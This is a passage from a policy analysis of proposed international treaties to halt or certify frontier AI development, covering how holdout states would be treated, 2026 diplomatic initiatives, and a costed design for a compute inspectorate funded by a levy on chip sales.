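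Scher and colleagues also provide for Protective Actions, though their summary describes enforcement more mildly. Enforcement begins with diplomacy and sanctions, and may escalate to "other means at their disposal to disrupt, slow, or impede ASI development". They treat Taiwan as a special case. It is outside the NPT but admits IAEA inspectors under an arrangement with the United States and the agency, and they suggest a similar one for AI.

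Unlike Iraq, outsiders would not have to pay for the oversight under either draft. The book draft mentions asset restrictions only as a form of pressure and does not assign frozen money to the agency. An outsider would lose access to chips and, in the worst case, the chips themselves.

### The case for including everyone, and the objections

Scher and colleagues defend global enforcement by arguing that ASI built anywhere would threaten everyone. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. A single holdout could therefore undo everyone else's restraint. They cite widespread expert estimates of around a 10% chance of human extinction and argue that no government would accept such a risk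 from, say, a nuclear power station.

The proposal predicts that force will rarely be used. It argues that a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly every other state by offering security and access to AI for permitted uses, and could sanction those that still refused. It defends the two-member council on the grounds that it reflects where power lies and that rules can change faster when fewer states have to agree.

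They also admit the agreement's main drawbacks. It would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and America's lead, inspectors might leak secrets, and governments could abuse a system that tracked researchers and monitored data centres. They reply that on the present course as few as one to ten people might end up controlling superintelligence, which would be a greater danger to freedom.

If the danger is as large as they believe, it is a strong argument against letting any state opt out, but a weaker one for letting a single member decide to attack. The more serious the accusation, the more an accused state needs someone impartial to examine the evidence, as Iraq in 2003 showed. Requiring a council vote before an attack, except when an ASI appeared to be only days away, would provide some protection. But the vote would take time, and in Scher and colleagues' version the United States or China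 could veto the attack.

The restrictions also have no clear end. The book draft would last indefinitely. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the halt once alignment research, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, has a years-long record of success and experts agree that its methods work, but they leave the details open. An outsider could not meet this condition through its own conduct, so the condition resembles Bosnia's open-ended requirements more than an order to destroy particular missiles.

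Some critics doubt that treaties are what restrains states. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* notes that four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the NPT took effect, and argues that American protection did more than the treaty to keep allies from building their own. MIRI's drafters cite the states that built bombs outside the NPT as a reason for stronger rules, but stronger rules do not remove a government's reasons for wanting the technology. If Free Beacon is right about American protection, the security that Scher and colleagues would offer members might achieve more than the threat of force.

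Distrust between the United States and China is another obstacle. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* raises two doubts: whether Washington would accept a freeze without being able to confirm that Beijing was honouring it, and whether Beijing would pause while American firms were ahead. Scher and colleagues also see little trust, so they want inspectors to have continuing physical access to chips. Inspection could resolve the first doubt but not the second, because even a perfectly verified freeze would preserve the American lead.

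Shlomit Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, rejects the nuclear comparison. Writing in Fortune (2026), she notes that governments ran nuclear programmes at identifiable sites, while private firms develop AI on commercial infrastructure spread around the world. She prefers the model of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) and its public lists.

### Certifying countries instead

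Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues (2023) developed this approach in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, which proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies, for meeting safety standards. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to them.

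The organisation could make both bans a condition of certification, so a member that kept trading with an uncertified neighbour would risk losing its own certificate. The import ban would be much harder to enforce than the export ban, because customs officers can count chips but cannot easily tell whether a manufacturer used an uncertified country's AI to design a washing machine.

Under Haydn Belfield's 2025 plan for a Secure Chips Agreement, an international AI agency would monitor whether countries regulated frontier AI properly, and countries without a certified system could not import advanced chips. Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models in a joint public-private project. A state outside that alliance might therefore meet every safety standard and receive its chips but still be excluded from the most advanced work. This would make it harder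 for the agreement's sponsors to persuade China that the standards were only about safety.

In the same year, Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a conditional AI safety treaty. Developers using more than a set amount of computation would have to undergo audits of their models, security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The treaty is conditional because work above the threshold could continue if it passed the audits, whereas MIRI's drafts would ban such work for as long as the danger lasted. A country with a large AI industry should therefore find this treaty easier to join. The summary of the proposal contains no rule for states that refuse to join.

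In an article for *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December, Trager (2026) updated the certification idea. He sees little hope for now of a binding US-China treaty on the pace of AI, and recommends a standard-setting body that governments could create within months by a declaration at a summit. The G7 founded the FATF in much the same way, with a short paragraph in a communiqué. The new body would certify countries that wrote its standards into law, name those that did not, and ask its members to trade AI technology only with countries that qualified. It would not send inspectors into companies.

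Trager lists what members could withhold. The Netherlands could refuse to supply its lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, and Germany could refuse to supply its optical equipment. South Korea could hold back memory chips, and Japan and Taiwan could hold back materials for making chips. The body would watch for violations by collecting data from companies that supply computing power to frontier developers, and leading developers would agree to share information with it directly.

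This plan demands much less of outsiders than MIRI's drafts. A state that stayed out would lose trade, but it would not face foreign inspectors on its territory or threats of bombing. The body could easily check whether a country had adopted the standards, because laws are public, but checking enforcement would be harder, as it has been for the FATF. Trager acknowledges that the body would not cover the frontier completely.

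He expects the United States and China to join, especially if their trading partners do. That may be too hopeful about the United States. Dutch lithography machines contain American technology, which the US government has already used to influence where the machines go, and the leading chip designers are American. A group of allies could impose a ban on a small country in a week, but banning the United States would require all the main suppliers to accept retaliation together.

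None of the certification plans explains in detail how it would be funded. The summaries of the 2023 proposal, Belfield's plan and the conditional treaty do not specify who would pay, and neither does Trager's account of how governments would set up his new body. Trager's body would cost less than an inspectorate because it would rely on national regulators, but it would still need money for staff to assess each country. If the members paid, the largest could threaten to withhold funding over a bad assessment.

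| Proposal | Treatment of outsiders | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues, 2023 | Import bans and possible denial of chips to uncertified countries | No payer in the summary |
| Belfield, 2025 | No advanced chips without certified regulation | No payer in the summary |
| Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025 | No rule in the summary | No payer in the summary |
| MIRI's book draft, 2025 | No AI chips, limits on other advanced chips, force as a last resort | All parties, on a scale derived from the UN's |
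| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | No AI chips, sanctions, force as a last resort | Council members only, at first the United States and China |
| Trager, 2026 | Members trade AI technology only with certified countries | No payer in the plan for founding the body |

### Rival initiatives in 2026

Governments have so far avoided the harder parts of these plans. On 16 July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. According to the news site Arab48, the founders include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Brazil and Ethiopia, and ten of the 29 are African. Neither the United States nor any EU member is a founder. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes the organisation as an attempt to shape the rules outside the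 UN system, though the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing.

The organisation's stated purpose is to promote cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Its account of the founding agreement mentions no inspectors, penalties for outsiders or scale of dues. China has offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. For many of the founders, such help is probably a better reason to join than fear of superintelligence. In Goldberg's interview *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation discusses why governments in the Global South see AI's risks differently from the few countries that lead its development.

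The leaders of Finland and Norway launched a different initiative in New York on 21 September. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies to accept mandatory testing before they release a model, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

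News reports disagreed about how many countries had signed. The published text lists 22 people, including two representing Finland and the president of the European Commission, so 20 countries and the Commission supported it. By the next day the number was 21 countries, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). More than 30 leaders had endorsed it by the end of October.

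None of the five permanent members of the Security Council was among the original signatories. ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) noted that India had not signed either. The British prime minister preferred to work on standards through the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. Kazakhstan's president signed the call two months after his country helped found the Shanghai organisation, so governments do not have to choose between the two camps.

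Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, said he would prefer a body like the IAEA within the UN. He wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because of the UN connection, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman*. The call to keep AI under human control has no rule for states that stay outside the institution and does not mention its funding. Nicolas Moës, who runs the policy organisation The Future Society, said that keeping control of frontier models would take financial as well as diplomatic and political capital, according to Finance.ua's *20 країн вимагають створити глобальний регулятор штучного інтелекту*.

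The civil-rights group AlgorithmWatch objected that negotiating a global agreement would take years while companies carried on as before. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, told the news agency AWP (cash.ch, *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*) that the EU and the United States could act now by enforcing existing laws and holding developers liable. This would reach most of the leading companies without requiring any state to consent to an inspectorate, but it would not reach Chinese firms that did no business in the West.

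France produced its own text, the Paris call for AI safety and security, on 9 November. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway also signed it, along with ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. The US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the leaders of Britain and Japan joined the meeting, but Arab48's list of signatories does not include their countries. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that France's announcement set no timetable or penalties.

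The United States and China have mostly talked to each other. On 20 September, four days before Presidents Trump and Xi were due to meet, senior officials promised further talks on AI safety (The Straits Times, *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*). The United States then announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). After the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026).

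These talks involve the same two countries as Scher and colleagues' council, but those countries are nowhere near agreeing to a halt. Trump has opposed calls to slow AI development, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). The American debate has also turned towards domestic rules. In the summer of 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded body modelled on FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers (Tech Policy Press, *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*). His proposal is clearer about funding than most of the international plans, but the body would have no authority over a foreign government.

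Countries without frontier developers may have more influence as customers. In a commentary summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr suggest that India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and EU members admit AI companies to their combined markets only after safety tests and independent audits. They want these countries to agree on a plan before the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. The requirements would apply to companies instead of governments, so they could affect American developers even if the United States never joined. They would do little about models that a government trains for its own use and never sells.

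## Designing the funding and reach of a compute inspectorate

The published plans contain little detail about money, so the figures here are for a hypothetical body. Suppose that the United States, China and most other countries create an inspectorate to check that nobody carries out a large AI training run without declaring it. It has 300 staff and monitors 200 large data centres, and its council decides by majority vote with no vetoes. Of these assumptions, the lack of vetoes is the least likely to survive a negotiation.

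### What it would cost

Pay is the largest uncertainty. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, say that inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A staff of 300 would cost $31.5 million a year at $105,000 each, the middle of the inspectors' range, and $300 million at $1 million each.

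The number of engineers an inspectorate needs depends on the work. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes placing inspectors inside the leading AI companies, with read-only access to code, internal messages and records of computer use. To recognise a forbidden experiment in those records, an inspector would probably need the skill to run one. Resident inspection also requires many staff. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that, under a 1987 missile treaty, thirty Americans lived beside a single Soviet factory for thirteen years. At that ratio, 300 people would cover ten sites.

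The estimate below therefore assumes 120 engineers, 20 at each of six leading companies, and 180 ordinary inspectors who visit data centres and check records. The companies could lend engineers for much less, but those engineers would have divided loyalties, as UNSCOM's borrowed staff did.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a scheme with two main parts. Governments would install special verification hardware in data centres. They would also build a separate data centre that each side had checked, where they could test one another's records without seeing the secrets in them. The chip price in the table is the 2025 price of an Nvidia H100 implied by Scher and colleagues' figures. The other equipment and overhead figures are guesses.

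| Item | Assumption | $ million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 120 engineers at $1 million, 180 inspectors at $105,000 | 138.9 |
| Travel, offices and security | $100,000 per person | 30.0 |
| Monitoring equipment | $2 million for each of 200 sites, replaced every four years | 100.0 |
| Jointly checked data centre | 2,000 chips at $31,250, as much again for the building and network, replaced every four years | 31.3 |
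| Total | | 300.2 |

Even if each of the 300 staff earned $1 million, the total would be about $461 million, less than the IAEA's members owe in dues for 2026.

The estimate leaves out technology that does not exist yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. Cloud companies' billing records and electricity meters are ready now. Chips that reliably count their own operations still need research. According to one estimate Ansari cites, chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years to deploy them widely enough.

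Existing tools also raise false alarms. An electricity meter cannot distinguish AI training from climate modelling, and Ansari found no published study of how often such monitoring is wrong. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want unusual readings to trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to accuse a powerful state's ally. False alarms would therefore lead to unnecessary inspections, and if there were enough of them, 180 inspectors would be too few.

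### A levy on chip sales

The rate of a levy on chip sales is the annual budget divided by annual sales. Nvidia, the largest supplier of AI chips, had data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Four such quarters would bring in $430.4 billion, so a budget of $300 million would need a rate of

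300 / 430,400 ≈ 0.07%,

or about $22 on a chip that costs $31,250.

A wider levy could be lower still. IT-Online's *Semiconductor revenue on track to hit $1,6trn this year* (2026) reports a forecast by the research firm Gartner that chipmakers will earn $1.555 trillion in 2026, with 36.5% of it coming from AI data centres. World Semiconductor Trade Statistics, an industry body, expects total sales of $1.803 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *WSTS Sees Global Semiconductor Sales Near $2.6 Trillion in 2027* (2026).

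| Sales covered | Annual sales | Rate for $300 million | Rate for $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's data-centre products | $430 billion | 0.070% | 0.116% |
| Chips for AI data centres | $568 billion | 0.053% | 0.088% |
| All chips | $1,803 billion | 0.017% | 0.028% |

The middle option, a levy on AI chips, seems fairest. A levy on Nvidia alone would favour its rivals, and a levy on all chips would make buyers of cars and washing machines pay for inspecting AI companies. Someone would have to decide which memory chips count as AI chips, but at these rates a mistake would cost little.

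Nvidia could easily absorb the whole $300 million charge. It made a net profit of $65.3 billion in the October quarter, so the charge equals about ten hours of profit. If Nvidia passed it on in full, the largest cloud companies would pay about $168 million and its other data-centre customers $132 million, based on their shares of its sales. Those companies would presumably pass some of it on to people who use AI.

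A fixed rate would cause the same problem as the fixed share of Iraq's oil. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose by 110% in a year, so a rate that was right in October 2025 would have raised more than twice the budget a year later. The rate would have been 0.084% on the previous quarter's revenue of $89.0 billion (Nvidia, 2026). The council should therefore set the budget first and recalculate the rate every year.

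The levy's main weakness is that one government would control most of the money. Nvidia is American, and charging the buyers instead would change little because most of the largest cloud companies are American too. If the US government stopped requiring payment, the inspectorate would be as vulnerable as the IAEA is to unpaid dues. Collecting double in the first year would build a reserve of one year's spending for an extra 0.07%. A much larger reserve would be affordable, but UNMOVIC's full account made it easy to keep that body open after its work had ended.

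Reliable meters inside every chip would cost far more than the inspectorate itself. If they added 1% to the price of Nvidia's data-centre products (another assumption), buyers would pay an extra $4.3 billion a year, 14 times the inspectorate's budget. The chips' owners should bear that cost, as possessors of chemical weapons do under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### The American charge on sales to China

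Washington has already imposed a much heavier charge on chips. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain sales to China. That December, President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China a more powerful chip, the H200, for a 25% charge. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told members of Congress that Trump had first asked for 50% and that he had offered 15%, according to *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026).

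The government collects the 25% through an import tariff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The chips are made in Taiwan and must pass through the United States for testing before they can go to China, and they incur the tariff when they enter the United States. Exports to China also may not exceed half the quantity that American customers buy for use in the United States, as Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports.

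Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips and related products to China in the quarter to 25 October, according to The Standard's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*. If the tariff applied to the full sale price, it would have yielded $600 million, or two years of the hypothetical inspectorate's budget. (The customs value may be lower than the sale price, so this is an upper estimate.)

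The income then stopped. On 17 November Nvidia said it was no longer shipping these products to China and gave no reason. About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. A researcher at Georgetown University, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), said China had largely refused delivery even before Nvidia stopped. A chip importer can therefore cut off an inspectorate's income by refusing to buy chips, much as Iraq did by refusing to sell oil.

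The charge may also be illegal. Dong (2026), in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, makes the fullest case against it:

- The export-control statute bans fees in connection with licence applications.
- The tariff statute lets a president adjust imports that threaten national security, but this tariff exempts almost all chips that stay in the country.
- The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the chips enter the United States only so that they can leave again.

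The Congressional Research Service considers all three points debatable. Defenders can say that the charge is formally an import tariff, and that a company could avoid it by making the chips in the United States. No court has settled the matter, partly because the companies that pay have little reason to sue when the government could respond to a loss by refusing the licences. Dong argues that rival chipmakers, cloud companies and some American states could sue instead.

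An inspection levy could avoid most of these objections. Congress would have to pass it, and it should cover both domestic and foreign sales, because the Supreme Court has allowed general taxes that do not single out exports. Calling it a fee for a government service would be riskier, since a percentage of the sale price is not clearly tied to the cost of inspecting any particular buyer.

### Oil and chips

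Sponsors would find it hard to charge states that refuse to join, as the Security Council charged Iraq. Iraq earned money from oil that outsiders could intercept, whereas a holdout spends money on chips, and every chip it buys adds to the computing capacity that worries the sponsors.

A regime that denies chips to outsiders earns nothing from them. Suppose its sponsors decided to sell after all, and tried to raise the whole $300 million from one holdout at the American rate of 25%. They would have to sell it $1.2 billion of chips, or 38,400 at $31,250 each. Running at full speed, these could perform 10²⁴ operations, the limit for a training run in MIRI's drafts, in

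10²⁴ / (38,400 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 26,300 seconds,

or a little over seven hours. The holdout would have paid for its inspectors by buying the means to break the rule they were enforcing.

The United States tried to compromise by allowing Nvidia to sell outdated chips to China. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's best (The Straits Times, *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*), but developers can still train advanced models on it.

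Refusing to trade also hurts a chip importer less in the short run than it hurt Iraq, which lost its income when it stopped selling oil. A state that stops buying chips keeps its money, and its existing chips go on working for years.

Most of the other conditions that made Iraq pay are also missing. Iraq had invaded a neighbour and had just lost a war. No likely AI holdout has recently been defeated, and a state that trains a large model outside a treaty has broken no rule it accepted. At least one permanent member of the Security Council would also probably protect almost any important holdout.

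An outside party may still control some of a holdout's money, since many governments keep reserves abroad, as Russia did. But without a finding of wrongdoing, taking those reserves would be hard to distinguish from theft. If a state's AI system had killed thousands of people in other countries, the Council might well agree on who was responsible and who should pay. The inspectorate could then use the Iraqi method of funding, but only after it had failed to prevent the disaster.

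### A permanent member of the Council

If China stayed out, its veto would leave the sponsors with no legal authority to inspect it. They also could not make China pay, but the levy would raise almost as much without it, because Nvidia's current forecast already assumes no revenue from data-centre computing products in China (Mint, *Nvidia Q3 results FY27*, 2026).

An American refusal would do far more damage, because inspectors would have no access to most of the world's AI chips or to most of the leading developers. The other members could still afford to fund the inspectorate. If the United States buys about three-quarters of all AI chips, in line with its share of computing capacity, the others could tax about $108 billion of sales as the chips entered their own countries, and would need a rate of 0.28% to raise $300 million.

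The best remaining way to put pressure on either the United States or China is to offer mutual inspection. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) suggests a modest version in which both countries would declare training runs above a set size and let monitors check the declarations. Neither would have to stop training, and each would get some warning of what the other was doing, which could be useful if neither expects a small lead to last. But a country that expected its lead to become permanent would have little reason to agree.

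Daley also describes how such a bargain could break down. The records that prove compliance also show how fast a country can bring computing power into use, so the country restricts access. The other side becomes suspicious and asks for more access, which increases the fear of spying. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that required inspections.

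AI Frontiers replies that AI companies already leak so much through staff turnover and hacking that inspectors would learn little more. That is plausible for commercial laboratories but less so for military projects, which may use the same data centres.

AI Frontiers suggests that if one of the two refused, the other could slow its work through export controls or sabotage. Governments have the legal power to impose export controls, but sabotaging a nuclear power's data centres would risk a war and would not produce any inspections.

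### A middle power that buys chips

Brazil is a useful example because it imports its advanced chips and has joined the Chinese-led AI organisation. If it refused to join the inspectorate, the Council could in theory order it to admit inspectors, but China or Russia could block the order. The suppliers could still use their own export laws to control what they sell to Brazil, but those laws give them no right to enter the country.

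Brazil would in effect pay the levy through the price of the chips it bought. If the members cut Brazil off, the inspectorate would lose that money, which would come to $3 million a year if Brazil accounted for 1% of sales. Spreading a small levy over all sales makes sense because the inspectorate would never need to keep a dangerous customer in order to pay its staff.

Denial would also cost the chipmakers little at present. The Vanguard USA reports that the investment bank Jefferies estimated new American export rules could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion next year, but Nvidia said unmet demand elsewhere would make up for it. Chipmakers will object more strongly when supply catches up with demand.

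The pressure on Brazil would build slowly, as its existing chips became obsolete, and China might offer replacements. Members could instead keep supplying chips on condition that Brazil let inspectors into the data centres that used them. Brazil could accept this without joining the treaty or opening anything else to inspection, and the inspectors would see most of what mattered. Members would have to set the condition before the first shipment, because they could not easily attach it to chips Brazil already had.

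### A small state that hosts foreign data centres

Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips rented them abroad. As a result, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Singapore, the smallest of the four, shows how much pressure outsiders can put on a host without the Council's help.

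The United States claims jurisdiction over chips in Singapore, whatever treaties Singapore has joined. A rule that the US Commerce Department released on 16 November 2026 applies to data centres anywhere in the world (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Suppliers need a licence to provide chips to a data centre that will give companies based in China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The rule can also cover chips already installed if the operator later starts renting them to such customers. If a data centre will not give information about its customers, the supplier must assume the worst (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

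The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had previously said its export rules did not cover renting out computing power. The department had also backed a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. A court might therefore reject part of the rule.

The American rule's limit corresponds to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At full speed, that many chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 16 days. An inspectorate enforcing MIRI's limit could not rely on the American rule to find violations, because the rule would miss many of them.

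Funding is easier to raise here than in the other two cases, because the owner of a data centre in Singapore is often a foreign company that needs new chips and has assets in member states. Singapore's government would not have to pay anything. The company would pay the levy when it bought the chips, and the inspectorate could also charge it an annual fee, much as the EU charges online platforms.

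The pressure would be strong, and it would come from companies as well as governments. Nvidia has reportedly told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, and the US Commerce Department has threatened import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion.

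An inspectorate could probably get into Singapore's data centres within months because Singapore is vulnerable to a chip embargo. Its access would not be evidence that Singapore had agreed freely or done anything wrong. Singapore should at least have a right of reply to the findings. The same rules would have to apply in every host country, or operators would move elsewhere.

### How long the leverage over chips will last

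All three cases depend on a few suppliers being able to withhold chips. The Australian Institute of International Affairs argues that this power is already weakening. Within a year of the American controls of 2022, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC was producing chips for a Huawei phone using a manufacturing process the controls were meant to deny it. Beijing's refusal of the H200s also suggests that this power is weakening, since China is trying to reduce its dependence on American technology.

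This evidence is weaker than it looks. A company that can make a small phone chip may not be able to produce large AI chips by the million. Beijing turned the H200s away while Chinese companies were short of computing power, so the refusal may be better evidence that it will tolerate shortages to become independent than that it is close to independence.

AI Frontiers argues that chip production is still so concentrated, and so hard to hide, that auditors could count the world's AI chips from the main suppliers' records and check the result against satellite images and electricity use. The resident inspectors it proposes would not need new technology either. This is a good response to the claim that verification is impossible, but it assumes that both countries let the auditors in. As Chinese factories make more of the world's chips, an accurate count will depend more on China's consent.

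The more advanced tools would also take years to deploy. Ansari cites an estimate that chips with reliable meters would be widespread five and a half to eight years after serious work began, and thinks the concentration of manufacturing that makes such meters practical may not last much longer than that. Counting chips may become less useful too, because, as Daley points out, a model can gain abilities by using more computation to answer each question, without a new training run to declare.

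Sponsors who want to offer chips in exchange for inspection access should do so soon, and inspect with billing records, electricity meters and resident engineers rather than wait for better monitoring hardware. They should also include China from the start, even if that means accepting weaker inspections. If China stays out until its factories can supply other states that refuse to join, the members will have little left to withhold from Brazil or Singapore.
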